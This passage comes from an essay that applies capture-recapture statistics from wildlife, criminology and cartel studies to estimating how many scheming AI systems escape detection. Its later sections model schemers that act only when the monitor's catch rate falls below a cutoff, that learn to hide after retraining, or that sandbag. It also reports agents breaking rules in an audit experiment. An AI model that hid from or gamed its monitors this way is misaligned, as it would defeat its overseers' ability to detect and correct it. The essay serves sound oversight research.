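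The selection procedure of Otis and colleagues recommended a poor estimator in seven of the 13 cases. Don called an estimate poor if its error was more than half that of simply counting the squirrels caught. The procedure selects the simplest model that the data don't reject, and sparse data reject few models, so it chose equal catchability (M0) most often. The jackknife gave reasonable estimates in ten cases and was most often the best estimator. The geometric series, which had been very accurate for the penned rabbits, generally overestimated the number of squirrels, often by more than 40 per cent.

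*Robustness of capture-recapture estimators to sample biases* found a related problem in simulated snowshoe hare populations that rise and fall. The program CAPTURE recommended models with different biases at different population sizes, so a change of model could look like a change in the number of hares. The paper recommends using one model throughout, preferably the jackknife. A developer comparing yearly estimates of scheming would have the same reason to keep to one method, although the comparison would still be misleading if catchability changed.

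### Trials with a response to capture

Trials on populations of known size provide much less evidence about animals whose catchability changes after capture. The main example of trap response in the 1978 monograph concerns wild deer mice in Colorado. Trappers caught 51 mice over six days. The estimated catchability was 0.32 before a mouse's first capture and 0.68 afterwards. The removal estimate, which allows for this change, was 56 mice, while ignoring the change gives about 51. The example shows how to make the correction, but because nobody knew the true number of mice, it can't show whether the corrected figure was right.

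In *An Evaluation of Mark-Recapture Estimators Utilizing Field and Computer Techniques*, Sefcik (1980) reported four trials on meadow vole populations of known size. After comparing nine estimators, he recommended a nonparametric method based on capture frequencies for populations that become trap-happy.

The evidence in this section on trap-shy animals comes only from simulation. In *Evaluation of estimators of population size based on simulation techniques*, trap-happy and trap-shy responses both biased estimates from ten occasions in the expected directions, though the results often fell between half and twice the true number. The study derived a separate correction for each response, but an analyst must know which way the animals responded to use either one, and that is uncertain for retrained AI systems.

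### How unequal the test populations were

When the true number is known, the coefficient of variation (CV) of catchability can be calculated for the whole population, including the individuals never caught. It was about 0.4 for the taxis with moving observers, 0.7 for the taxis with fixed stations and 0.9 for the penned rabbits. In the example of 100 careless and 900 careful schemers, the CV was 2.1, and it rose to 2.9 when the careful ones became harder to catch. The good results for Chao's formula and the jackknife therefore come from populations whose catchability was far less unequal than that of the schemers.

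A trial with a low catch is not necessarily comparable to the schemer example. In the smallest taxi subset, observers had seen only 76 of the 420 cabs, or 18 per cent, similar to the 12 per cent of schemers caught in the harder version of the example. But most of the missing taxis had been missed by chance, and the full ten days of observation found well over half of the fleet. Ten more passes over the schemers would find only about 17 of the 882 still missing.

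The taxi drivers also had nothing to gain from a low count. Rabbits may avoid traps because they are wary, but not to influence what the trapper concludes. None of these trials tested an estimator on individuals that avoided capture in order to influence the estimate.

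## Field studies of animals that avoid traps

In the examples so far, most schemers were careful and hard to catch. Biologists have seldom been able to show that most animals in a wild population are hard to trap, because an animal that stays out of traps leaves no record. They have tried in only a few cases, including a population of brushtail possums in New Zealand, where the species is an invasive pest.

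### A population with a wary majority

Vattiato, Garvey and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control*, analysed catches from a 120-hectare forest reserve in North Canterbury. Trappers installed 66 kill traps there in May 2021 and later raised the number to 105, enough for every possum to have at least one in its home range. A possum has to put its head through an opening to trigger a trap. The record contains 140 possums. A dead possum can't be recaptured, so the evidence about catchability comes from how catches fell over time, as with the removal estimator.

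If all possums were equally catchable, catches would fall by a constant percentage each week. If some were much easier to catch than others, catches would fall quickly at first and then level off. The researchers built a simulation in which the chance of catching a possum on a given night has two parts:

chance of capture = chance of meeting a trap × chance of triggering it once met

The first part depends on how far the traps are from the centre of the possum's home range. The second differs between possums, and the simulation draws it from a beta distribution whose mean and variance are unknown. The researchers fitted the model using approximate Bayesian computation. They tried 30,000 random combinations of the mean, the variance and the initial number of possums, and kept the 300 whose simulated catches came closest to the real ones.

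| Quantity | Range tried | Median of the 300 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of triggering a trap once met | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.56 |
| Variance of that chance | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Initial number of possums | 140 to 280 | 156 | 141 to 268 |

The abstract of *Invasive mammal control selects for trap-recalcitrant behaviour and personality* (Johnstone, Garvey and Hickling, 2024) gives a "mean nightly probability of interaction with traps" of 0.28. This figure applies only to a possum that has already met a trap, so it is not the nightly catchability. The paper reports that the chance of killing a given possum in the reserve was about 0.30 per week at the start, which works out at roughly 5 per cent per night. The research institute Landcare Research filmed traps set within the ranges of 18 radio-collared possums and got a similar figure, a 7 per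 cent chance that a single leghold trap would catch a particular possum in one night.

The fitted beta distribution is U-shaped, so most possums would either almost always or almost never trigger a trap they met. Vattiato and colleagues describe a smaller, very trappable group and a larger "trap-shy" one, though these possums were wary from the outset rather than made wary by capture. They give no group sizes, but the median values for the mean and variance imply that about 57 per cent of possums would have less than a 0.1 chance of triggering a trap they met, 27 per cent would have more than a 0.5 chance, and 16 per cent would fall in between.

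The same values give a coefficient of variation of 1.3, higher than for the taxis or the penned rabbits but lower than for the hypothetical schemers. If live traps had produced the same pattern, and all possums had met them equally often, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would have been about 36 per cent of the true number. But the intervals in the table are wide. If the mean were at the top of its interval and the variance were the same, the estimate would be 69 per cent.

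The number of possums that escaped is also very uncertain, with estimates from 1 to 128. The upper figure depends on the researchers' assumption, made in advance, that the population was no larger than 280. This was reasonable because cameras and chew cards (baited cards that record bite marks) also showed a large decline, but the limit could not have come from the catches alone.

The possums may have been less wary than the fitted distribution implies. When the researchers used the fitted model to simulate eight months of trapping, a median of 50 possums survived, about a third of the starting population. Johnstone and colleagues estimated that trappers in the real reserve had removed over 95 per cent within 20 weeks. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the simulation used a regular grid of traps on a different area. But the model, which splits the possums into two groups, fits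 the catches better than it predicts how many possums would be left.

### How common unequal catchability and trap responses are

The largest survey of these patterns here covers small mammals. Hammond and Anthony (2006), in *Mark–Recapture Estimates of Population Parameters for Selected Species of Small Mammals*, ran 1,535 data sets from 33 species through the program CAPTURE. In the larger data sets, they found individual heterogeneity in every species. They also found strong responses to capture in several, and close relatives often responded in opposite directions:

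| | Trap-shy | Trap-happy |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | cottontails | |
| Squirrels and chipmunks | yellow-pine chipmunk, northern flying squirrel | eastern chipmunk, Townsend's chipmunk, Richardson's ground squirrel |
| Pocket mice | little pocket mouse | Great Basin pocket mouse |
| Voles | prairie vole | California vole, meadow vole |
| Other mice and rats | | western harvest mouse, deer mouse, pinyon mouse, hispid cotton rat |

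If the penned cottontails in the 1967 trial were also trap-shy, this may have offset the error from heterogeneity and helped bring Chao's estimate so close to their true number.

For small samples, CAPTURE most often selected model M0, as it had for the English grey squirrels, because differences in catchability are rarely detectable in sparse data. For example, suppose trappers catch unmarked animals on 10 of 50 chances and marked animals on 12 of 40. The recapture rate is 0.3 and the first-capture rate is 0.2, but the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so a test would not reject equality. With ten times as many chances and the same rates, the difference would be about 3.4 standard errors. A developer with a dozen detected schemers could easily pass a test of equal catchability, but that would be very weak evidence that schemers are equally catchable.

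Model Mh gave significantly larger estimates than M0, Mt or Mb, as expected if individuals differ.

In *Trap‐dependence in capture–recapture studies*, Cachelou, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence from vertebrates on immediate trap-dependence, in which capture on one occasion changes the chance of capture on the next. Where it occurs, it is usually trap-happiness. But populations of the same species often differ, and within a population the response can vary with sex, age, social status or the type of mark.

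Some of this apparent trap-happiness could come from individual differences in catchability. In the example of 100 careless and 900 careful schemers, capture changes nobody's behaviour, yet the second pass catches 37 per cent of those caught on the first pass and only 4.6 per cent of the rest. Cachelou and colleagues likewise argue that trap-dependence reflects differences between individuals, including between bold and shy animals. Trap-shyness may also be under-recorded, because an animal that avoids traps can look like one that has died or left.

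Heterogeneity and trap-happiness, the most common patterns in the field, both make estimates too low. Trap-happiness would probably be less common among AI systems. A live trap usually contains food, and the animal goes free afterwards, so it can benefit from returning. By contrast, a developer that catches a model scheming is more likely to retrain it.

### Wariness before the first capture

Some animals change their behaviour after meeting a trap even if it did not catch them. In *Personality, sex and capture biases*, Johnstone, Price and Garvey (2024) tested 28 wild-caught stoats with three kinds of trap. Stoats that were shyer, less active and less drawn to new things took longer to trigger a trap and were less likely to trigger one at all. Shy females avoided the traps most.

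The researchers disabled the traps so they could film stoats' repeated encounters with them over 81 nights. The box trap would have caught three in four stoats at their first encounter, according to the research institute's account in Scimex's *Shy stoats avoid tripping traps*. Stoats that did not trigger the first trap they met were quite likely to avoid all traps later.

This kind of learning makes the removal estimator undercount. Suppose 200 stoats each have a 40 per cent chance of meeting a box trap on any night. Three in four trigger the first trap they meet, and the others avoid traps from then on. On the first night, 80 stoats meet a trap, of which 60 trigger it and 20 turn away. On the second night, 48 of the remaining 120 meet a trap for the first time, and 36 of them trigger it. The removal estimate is 60² / (60 − 36) = 150, which leaves out the 50 stoats that refuse their first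 trap.

Trapping for more nights would not reveal the error, because first captures fall by 40 per cent every night, exactly as they would in a population of 150 equally catchable stoats. An AI system could produce the same pattern if it noticed a monitor without triggering it and then became more careful, because the record would include neither the encounter nor the change.

The stoat trial probably understates wariness in the wild, since every animal in it had already entered a trap once. Most research on personality and capture has this limitation, and the results are mixed even among animals that researchers can catch. In *Do high recapture rates indicate representative sampling?*, Johnstone, McArthur and Banks (2023) studied the mountain pygmy-possum, an endangered Australian marsupial. They measured personality by hanging each captured animal in a cloth bag and timing how long it stayed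 still. Individuals differed consistently on this test, but their scores had no significant effect on the chance of recapture.

Animals caught in previous years were more likely to be recaptured than animals caught for the first time. The new animals were also more cautious at feeding stations, returning mainly to stations sheltered between boulders. The new animals were mostly young, so the difference could reflect age as well as experience of traps.

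The method of capture may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Animals must choose to enter baited traps, so these traps tend to catch bold individuals. *Shy or bold, all get caught* (Brogi, Brivio and colleagues, 2026) describes a stickleback experiment in which hand nets caught fish with a wider range of boldness than passive traps did. Brogi's team caught chamois, a mountain goat-antelope, by darting them or driving them into nets. The team then watched 25 of them alongside uncaught members of the same groups, a comparison that few field studies have managed. Caught and uncaught animals behaved alike on all four traits that varied consistently between individuals: eating, resting, standing and staying near the centre of the group.

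Even active capture involved some selection. The team darted only males, partly because females usually fled before a shooter could get within 40 metres. For AI systems, a test that tempts an agent to misbehave resembles a baited trap, and a thorough investigation of randomly chosen agents is closer to active capture.

### What a second method finds

The pygmy-possum study shows that a trapping record can look nearly complete when animals are still missing. Over four nights, trappers caught 53 individuals and recaptured 81 per cent of them. First captures fell from 31 on the first night to 11, 7 and 4 on the following nights. A removal model fitted to those counts estimates a population of about 56, which would mean that only three animals were never caught.

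The researchers then filmed feeding stations placed within 5 metres of the trap sites. They could tell whether the animal was marked in 1,058 visits by pygmy-possums, and in 312 of these, or 29.5 per cent, it was unmarked. The cameras can't show how many animals made those 312 visits. The most frequent marked visitor appeared 45 times, and at that rate seven uncaught animals would account for all of them. Marked visitors appeared about 15 times on average, and at that rate there would be about 20 uncaught animals. There would be more if uncaught animals visited less often. The true number therefore seems well above three.

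Recapture rates look reassuring partly because they describe only animals already caught. *Population Estimation and Trappability of the European Badger (Meles meles)* compares two ways of calculating how catchable badgers are. The average catch was 69 per cent of the badgers known to be alive, but 34 per cent of the estimated whole population.

A second method can also show whether falling catches mean fewer animals or warier ones. In the Canterbury possum reserve, the effort needed to remove one possum rose 47-fold, from 12 trap nights at the start to 560 after 20 weeks. If the remaining possums had been as easy to catch as the original population, this rise would mean that about 2 per cent were left. But cameras at the traps showed that a possum's chance of dying when it met a trap had fallen by 59 per cent, because trapping had left the warier animals behind. That explains a 2.4-fold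 rise in effort. The remaining factor of 19 implies that about 5 per cent of the possums were left. This calculation assumes that survivors still met traps as often as before.

*Too cautious to catch* (Hess, 2026) describes what happened when researchers changed the bait and then the trap. After a long operation in a small Canterbury reserve, possibly the same one, cameras showed possums sniffing and climbing around the traps without putting their heads in. In a field trial of a new bait, Oreo biscuits, trappers caught one possum in the nine days before they used it. They then laid trails of the biscuits leading into the traps and caught 15 in 20 days. The low catch before then had made possums look much scarcer than they were.

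By day 30 the cameras were recording only one surviving possum, which ate the biscuits around the trap but would not reach inside. The researchers added a more open trap, which caught the possum two nights later. An animal only has to walk past a camera to be recorded, but to be caught in a live trap it has to approach a strange object and enter. *Snap happy*, a review of camera-trap studies, also identifies this advantage of cameras.

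Vattiato and colleagues simulated the effect of adding a second lure when trapping possums. With one lure, a median of 50 possums remained after eight months. Adding another that was equally attractive on average reduced this to 21, and adding one twice as attractive reduced it to 7. The simulations assumed that a possum's response to one lure was unrelated to its response to the other, which the researchers call a best case. A second trap or lure is less useful if the same animals avoid both, as when a wary possum avoids traps whatever the lure.

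Box traps worked better for stoats at one end of the personality range, and tunnel traps for those at the other. Using both should catch more kinds of stoat, but it could make a Lincoln-Petersen estimate too high because stoats that are easier to catch in one type of trap are harder to catch in the other. Vattiato and colleagues found almost no data on whether a predator's response to one lure is independent of its response to another.

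## Estimates of people and firms that hide

Researchers have used arrest records to estimate how many cannabis users, cannabis growers, gun owners and drunk drivers the police never caught. An economist has used a regulator's decisions to estimate how often it catches price-fixing firms. These people and firms are closer to hidden schemers than possums or taxis are, because they have a reason to avoid detection and can learn how. Offenders know that the police are looking for them, and an arrest can show them what the police look for.

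Police records usually contain many people with one arrest and few with two. If an arrest doesn't change a person's chance of being arrested again, this pattern means the police rarely catch people and have missed most of them. But the pattern also appears when people learn from a first arrest how to avoid a second. Statisticians call the resulting excess of single captures one-inflation.

### Learning from a first arrest

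Suppose the number of times each of 1,000 offenders is arrested during a study follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. In a second version of the study, half of those arrested learn enough from their first arrest to avoid any more.

| | Nobody learns | Half of those arrested learn |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrested | 368 | 368 |
| Arrested once | 368 | 500 |
| Arrested twice | 184 | 92 |
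| Arrested three times | 61 | 31 |
| Arrested four times or more | 19 | 9 |
| Chao's formula | 1,000 | 1,991 |
| Zelterman's formula | 1,000 | 2,054 |

Learning moves 132 people from the lower rows into the single-arrest row, and both estimates roughly double. Chao's formula squares the number of people caught once (f₁) and divides by the number caught twice (f₂). Learning raises f₁ and lowers f₂, and both changes inflate the estimate. They also distort Zelterman's formula, which criminologists often use, because it estimates the average number of arrests as 2f₂/f₁. This is the most extreme form of trap-shyness, because catchability falls to zero for the people who learn.

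*Estimation of the population size by using the one-inflated positive Poisson model* (Godwin and Böhning, 2017) proposes a correction that gives single arrests a separate parameter, so the arrest rate is estimated only from people arrested at least twice. In the example, the estimated average is 3 × 31 / 92, or about one arrest per offender. At that rate, 63.2 per cent of offenders should have at least one arrest, so the 632 people arrested give an estimated total of 632 / 0.632, or 1,000 offenders.

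They argue that a person must have both the desire and the ability to avoid capture, and that one-inflation arises when the first capture supplies whichever was missing. Opiate users in Rotterdam could always stay away from a voluntary methadone programme, but some may have wanted to only after finding it more unpleasant than they expected. Street prostitutes in Vancouver already wanted to avoid arrest, and Rossmo and Routledge (1990), who studied them in *Estimating the Size of Criminal Populations*, thought that the prudent ones learned how to do so without giving up street prostitution.

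Godwin and Böhning reanalysed seven data sets, including five on people:

| Population | People in the record | Chao's formula | One-inflated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street prostitutes in Vancouver | 886 | 1,752 | 1,017 |
| Opiate users in Rotterdam | 2,029 | 3,563 | 2,501 |
| Illegal immigrants in the Netherlands | 1,880 | 9,274 | 3,455 |
| Drunk drivers | 9,419 | 91,333 | 30,479 |
| Owners of illegal firearms | 2,638 | 48,184 | 15,334 |

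Across all seven, Chao's formula gives estimates 43 to 214 per cent higher than those from the one-inflated model. Under that model, between 34 and 69 per cent of those caught could not be caught again.

The corrected figures can depend on very few people. The police caught 2,561 firearm owners once, 72 twice and five three times. The model estimates the arrest rate without using single captures, so that rate depends heavily on the five people caught three times. If there had been two of them, the estimate would be about 34,000 instead of 15,334, and if there had been ten, it would be about 9,000.

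The model also assumes that everyone has the same arrest rate before learning. When Godwin and Böhning added nationality, age and gender to the analysis of illegal immigrants, their estimate rose from 3,455 to 6,272. They describe their estimator as a lower bound if people also differ in other ways.

### Other explanations for single arrests

If most offenders are rarely arrested, the arrest record can look almost the same as it would with learning. Suppose 500 offenders average one arrest each and never learn, and another 31,900 average 0.01. The expected counts differ from the right-hand column of the first table by at most about two people in each row, but the population is 32,400 instead of 1,000. The one-inflated model would still estimate about 1,000.

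Godwin and Böhning suggest plotting the ratios 2f₂/f₁, 3f₃/f₂ and so on, which should all be equal if everyone has the same arrest rate. An unusually low first ratio suggests one-inflation. But in the example, the first ratio is about 0.37 and the later ones are about one, whether the single arrests come from people who learned to avoid a second arrest or from an elusive majority. Measures of fit don't reliably distinguish these explanations either. In Godwin and Böhning's simulations, a model with two groups often fitted one-inflated data better than the true model did, although its population estimates were far too high.

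A third explanation implies a smaller population. Suppose 316 offenders were always going to be caught exactly once, and another 500 average one arrest each. The expected counts are again the same, but the population is 816. Godwin and Böhning describe this as a model in which some of the extra single captures come from people who would otherwise not have been caught. They prefer to assume that only people already caught change their behaviour, but they acknowledge that the data can't show which version is right. Böhning (2021) later proved that the two versions always have the same maximum likelihood.

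Even if learning is the right explanation, the number of offenders still active depends on what people learned. In the example, 316 of the 632 people arrested avoid any further arrest. If those 316 have given up crime, 684 offenders remain active at the end of the study, but if they have learned to hide, all 1,000 do. Similarly, a developer that caught many models scheming once and few twice would not know whether retraining had stopped the scheming or taught the models to hide it. Most of the single detections could also come from a large group of careful schemers.

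### Street cannabis users in Italy

Farcomeni and Scacciatelli (2013), in *Heterogeneity and behavioral response in continuous time capture-recapture*, tried to estimate heterogeneity and the response to capture together. They used two years of Italian police reports, starting in 2006, on adults caught in public with small amounts of cannabis. Each person was identified by a national tax code. The police reported 50,785 people once, 1,124 twice, 60 three times and four people four times.

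In their model, a person's risk of being reported at any moment is the product of four things:

- a personal factor that nobody has measured
- the effects of age, sex and region
- a general risk that changes over time
- a multiplier φ that applies once the person has been reported often enough to respond

Farcomeni and Scacciatelli tried several starting points for the response. The model fit best when the response began after the second report, with φ = 0.20, meaning the risk fell to a fifth of its earlier level. This timing matches the legal penalties, since the first two offences normally led only to a warning, while a third could lead to the loss of a driving licence or to compulsory treatment.

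The population estimate depends heavily on which parts of the model they keep:

| Model | Estimated street users |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.27 million |
| No response to capture | 2.37 million |
| No unmeasured differences between people | 2.42 million |
| No change in risk over time | 1.56 million |
| Chao's formula | 1.20 million |
| Model Mh with a gamma distribution | 7.32 million |

Allowing for trap-shyness usually lowers an estimate, but here it raises the estimate by 0.9 million. The response begins only after the second report, so it can explain a shortage of third reports but not why so few people had a second. If third reports would have been more common without this response, people must differ more in catchability than the counts indicate, and more of them must be missing from the reports.

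But the counts show no obvious shortage of third reports. Of the 51,973 people reported at least once, 2.3 per cent were reported again. Of the 1,188 reported at least twice, 5.4 per cent had a third report, although they had less time left to get one. If their risk did fall to a fifth of its earlier level, they must have been far easier to catch than other users to begin with. Yet the fitted model has only weak unmeasured differences between people. Region doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The fitted risk is about eight times as high in central Italy as elsewhere, but the share of people reported again is between 2.0 and 2.5 per cent in every region.

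The estimate is much less certain than its standard error of 91,000 suggests. Farcomeni and Scacciatelli note that this error leaves out the uncertainty from choosing a model, and that the apparent response could be due to chance. They also can't tell whether people who disappeared from the record stopped using cannabis or began using it at home while friends bought it for them.

They had no true figure to check their result against. Assuming that two thirds of users could be caught in the street, they estimated that Italy had about 5 million adult users in total. The official estimate was slightly under 4.7 million, and an estimate based on the ratio of dealers to users was about 3 million. The three estimates count slightly different groups.

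### Offenders who learn from other people's arrests

Cannabis growers can change their methods before the police ever catch them. Bouchard (2007) applied Zelterman's formula to arrests from 1998 to 2002 and estimated that about 45,000 growers in Quebec were at risk of arrest. Bouchard made separate estimates for growers who used soil and for hydroponic growers, who raise plants in liquid and often work indoors. Hydroponic growers could earn a great deal while systematically avoiding the police.

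Bouchard thought that this success might lead other growers to adopt hydroponics. He also saw police pressure as one reason growers had already moved from outdoor to indoor cultivation. A grower who moves indoors after a neighbour's arrest has become wary without being caught. A model of response to capture cannot estimate this change, because it relies on the grower's own first arrest.

If some growers learn from their first arrest how to avoid a second, the record contains too many growers arrested exactly once (one-inflation), and Zelterman's formula can give too high an estimate. If others adopt a technique that makes arrest very unlikely, they contribute almost nothing to the record, and the estimate can be too low. The estimate covers only growers "at risk of being arrested", and it can fall as growers become better at hiding, even if their number stays the same.

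A later study, Bouchard's *Estimating Risks of Arrest and Criminal Populations* (2019), uses a regression model to adjust for measured differences between offenders. Police in Quebec had arrested 4,989 people for offences involving amphetamine-type drugs, and the model estimates that another 42,541 were at risk of arrest, with an interval of 36,936 to 48,145. The model adjusts for age, gender and year of first arrest, but these variables don't show whether a person became more careful after being arrested or seeing someone else arrested.

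### Cartels caught by the European Commission

Firms that secretly fix prices are perhaps the closest parallel to AI systems under continual development, because they can respond to detection by changing how they work. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) studied 492 firms that the European Commission caught in 110 cartel cases between 1984 and 2005. Of these firms, 94 were repeat offenders.

Ormosi used the Cormack-Jolly-Seber model, which follows each firm only after its first capture, and treated each year as one capture occasion. The model estimates the chance that a firm survives from one year to the next and the chance that the Commission catches it if it has survived. A firm survives if it still exists, still takes part in cartels at least some of the time, and can still be caught.

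Gaps between captures let us estimate the chance of capture separately from the chance of survival. Suppose the Commission catches a firm in the first and third of four years. The firm must have survived the second year, so the Commission missed it that year. In the fourth year, the Commission may have missed the firm again, or the firm may have left the catchable population. The model includes both possibilities in the probability of the firm's capture history.

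The estimated chance of capture was below 20 per cent in all but three years and often below 10 per cent. Ormosi notes that two earlier studies had used different models and reached similar estimates of the annual chance of detection, no more than 13 to 17 per cent in the United States and about 13 per cent in the European Union. Both studies also relied on cartels that authorities had caught. Ormosi later extended the data to 588 firms caught between 1985 and 2009.

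The survival estimates show a strong response to capture. A year after the Commission caught them, 29 per cent of firms were still catchable, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 41 per cent. In each later year, 88 per cent of the firms that were still catchable remained so. Of 100 firms caught in one year, 17 or 18 would still be catchable five years later.

The other firms may have closed, stopped colluding or learned to collude without being caught, and Ormosi's model can't estimate how many did each. He argues that a high disappearance rate is good regardless, because avoiding detection takes effort and makes a cartel harder to sustain. That may be less true of an AI system, which might need very little effort to hide its deception after retraining.

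The model doesn't estimate how many firms were in cartels, and dividing 492 by an annual detection rate would not give that number. The rate applies to firms the Commission had already caught. Ormosi treats it as an upper limit for the whole population, arguing that firms never caught can't be easier to catch than firms in the record. But this doesn't follow if capture makes firms more careful. Firms that became harder to catch without disappearing altogether would lower the estimate, possibly below the true rate for firms not yet caught.

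Members of a cartel are also often caught together. A single raid or confession can expose all of them. The 110 cases involved 685 offences, about six per case. Ormosi tested for the extra variation that joint detection causes and widened his intervals to allow for it. Anyone counting AI agents would need a similar allowance if one discovery led investigators to many copies of the same model.

### Victims of modern slavery and overlapping lists

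People who exploit victims of modern slavery may hide them, and some victims may also avoid the authorities. In 2014 the UK Home Office published an estimate that the country had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The statistician Bernard Silverman produced the estimate from six lists, kept by organisations such as police forces, local authorities and charities, which together contained 2,744 people.

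He used a log-linear model, which predicts how many people should appear on each combination of lists and uses that pattern to estimate how many are on none. The model can include interactions between lists. For example, a charity's list and the police's list will overlap more if the charity refers victims to the police, and less if victims who trust the charity avoid the police.

Whitehead and colleagues argued in 2019 that the UK estimate was unreliable because the data didn't satisfy the method's assumptions. Silverman returned to the problem in 2020 and found that a small proportion of the possible models gave quite different answers, and that some ways of choosing a model could select one of these. He still defended the general approach and developed a Bayesian version that gave stable results on the data sets he tried. However, a method can give stable results that are wrong.

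Later work has tried to make the assumption about dependence weaker and easier to judge. In *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) show that, in the simplest version, two lists need to be independent only among people who have the same recorded characteristics and are missing from all the other lists.

Suppose that, among people missing from all the other lists, 300 are on the police list only, 200 are on a charity's list only, and 20 are on both. If the two lists are independent within this group, the number of people on no list is 300 × 200 / 20 = 3,000. If being on the charity's list doubles the odds of being on the police list, the number is 6,000, and if it halves them, 1,500. Only knowledge of how the two organisations work can help to choose between these figures. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy also provide a sensitivity analysis that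 shows how the estimate changes when the assumption is wrong.

Their approach also needs fewer overlaps between lists. A log-linear model of five lists with every interaction except the highest-order one needs people on all 31 possible combinations of lists. Applying the new assumption to three of the five lists requires only seven combinations. This would help when many pairs of lists have few people in common. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy tested the method on simulated data and on deaths in Peru's internal conflict, but the true number of deaths is unknown.

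Another common approach sorts people into hidden classes, each with its own chances of appearing on each list. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, 2020) proved that population size is identifiable, as in model Mh, only with at least twice as many lists as classes. One popular program allows five classes by default, so it would need at least ten lists. Researchers had used the method with fewer than ten lists to estimate killings in El Salvador, disappearances in Sri Lanka and the number of women held in sexual slavery by the Japanese military in an Indonesian city.

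In Aleshin-Guendel's example with two lists, two different pairs of classes fit the same records exactly, but one implies that the lists missed 31.6 per cent of the population and the other 21.9 per cent.

The true population size is unknown for every case in this section, so researchers can't measure the errors as they did for penned rabbits and Edinburgh taxis. Binette and Steorts proposed a partial substitute in 2022. An analyst can treat the people on one list as a complete population, estimate its size from how the other lists overlap within it, and compare the result with the list's known length. This can reveal a method that fails even on recorded people, but it can't show how well the method counts victims whom no organisation has recorded.

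## What changes when deceivers choose whether to risk being caught

Unlike a possum or a taxi, a schemer may know that its developers are looking for it, and it can avoid capture by behaving well while they look. Its catchability is the product of two chances:

p = chance that it acts × chance that the monitor catches it if it acts

Developers can plant known cases to measure the chance that a monitor catches a schemer that acts. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic do this. The companies write transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do and check whether their monitors flag them. Even realistic planted cases give no information about the chance that a schemer acts in the first place. Suppose 1,000 schemers each act on 1 per cent of occasions, and the monitor catches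 90 per cent of those that act. On a single occasion, ten should act and the monitor should catch nine. Dividing nine by 0.9 gives an estimate of ten, which leaves out the 990 schemers that didn't act.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of scheming AI systems, so the population sizes in these examples come from the standard models, not from data on AI. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's formula to the output of language models, but to estimate how many distinct items further sampling could produce. The closest published model may be the one in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), though it estimates how dangerous systems are rather than how many of them are hiding something. It takes the most severe danger that any safety test detects as a lower bound on how dangerous a system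 is. If the tests stop at some level of severity while systems keep improving, the bound falls further below the true level of danger.

### A simple choice rule

Suppose a schemer gains g if it acts and nobody notices, and loses L if the monitor catches it. If it believes the chance of capture is q, acting is worthwhile when (1 − q)g is greater than qL, which means when

q < g / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 9, the cutoff is 10 per cent. The cutoff comes from a version of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of deterrence, in which people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking it.

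If every schemer knew the true chance of capture, either all of them would act or none would. A monitor that could catch 9 per cent of attempts would face 1,000 active schemers and catch 90 of them on each pass, but if it could catch 11 per cent, no schemer would act and it would catch none.

The change is more gradual when schemers misjudge the risk of being caught. In the table, 1,000 schemers all have the 10 per cent cutoff. Half overestimate the risk and half underestimate it, and about two thirds of their estimates are within a factor of 1.65 of the true value. Each schemer makes the same error on every pass.

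| Monitor's chance of catching an attempt | Schemers that act | Expected catch per pass | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 999 | 20 | 999 |
| 5% | 917 | 46 | 917 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| 20% | 83 | 17 | 83 |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The estimate is always right about the number of schemers that act, but it undercounts the total by more as the monitor improves. Methods that allow for unequal catchability don't help, because the active schemers are all equally catchable and the waiting ones, with p = 0, never appear in the data. The data would therefore pass a test for model M0, and Chao's lower bound would also be about 83 in the fourth row.

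The better monitor still helps, because 917 schemers are holding back. They would start to act if they thought the monitor was weaker, or if the possible gain grew. With g = 9 and L = 9, for example, the cutoff rises to 50 per cent. A low count at today's stakes is therefore weak evidence about what the same systems would do with more to gain.

The schemers that the monitor catches are also unusual. When the true chance of capture is 20 per cent, every schemer that acts believes it is below 10 per cent. A developer that studied only those it caught would conclude that schemers are reckless, although more than nine in ten are cautious enough to wait.

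*There are two fundamentally different constraints on schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two consequences of being caught that would make up L. Training may change the system's aims, and developers may draw conclusions about the system from its bad behaviour and stop using it. One caught escape attempt is probably too little to train on effectively, but it gives developers strong evidence about the system. L could therefore be large from the first capture, mainly because of how developers would respond.

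The same essay points out that looking aligned isn't always a schemer's best strategy. In a test of persuasion, a schemer might try to look less persuasive than it is. A monitor looking for forbidden actions would find nothing to flag, because the schemer hides its ability by doing badly.

### How well current agents judge the risk

The choice rule assumes that agents respond to the chance and size of a penalty, and some do. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models choose a supplier under an environmental rule. The cheapest compliant supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest noncompliant one. With a fine of $7,200, breaking the rule saves $2,400 if there is no audit and loses $4,800 if there is one, so the cutoff is an audit probability of one third. With a fine of $2,400, an agent could not lose money by breaking the rule, because the fine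 would only cancel the saving.

Few of the models followed this logic consistently. When the rule was a command and the fine was $2,400, five of the 12 always complied. Gemini 3 Flash came closer to the prediction, because mentioning the small fine and an unlikely audit cut its compliance from 100 to 34 per cent. But with the large fine and a "likely" audit, when the logic predicted compliance, it complied in only 18 per cent of trials. The agent was told in that condition that the rule was not mandatory, which may explain part of the result. The violations were not necessarily scheming, since the agents cited the rule openly in 96 per cent of them.

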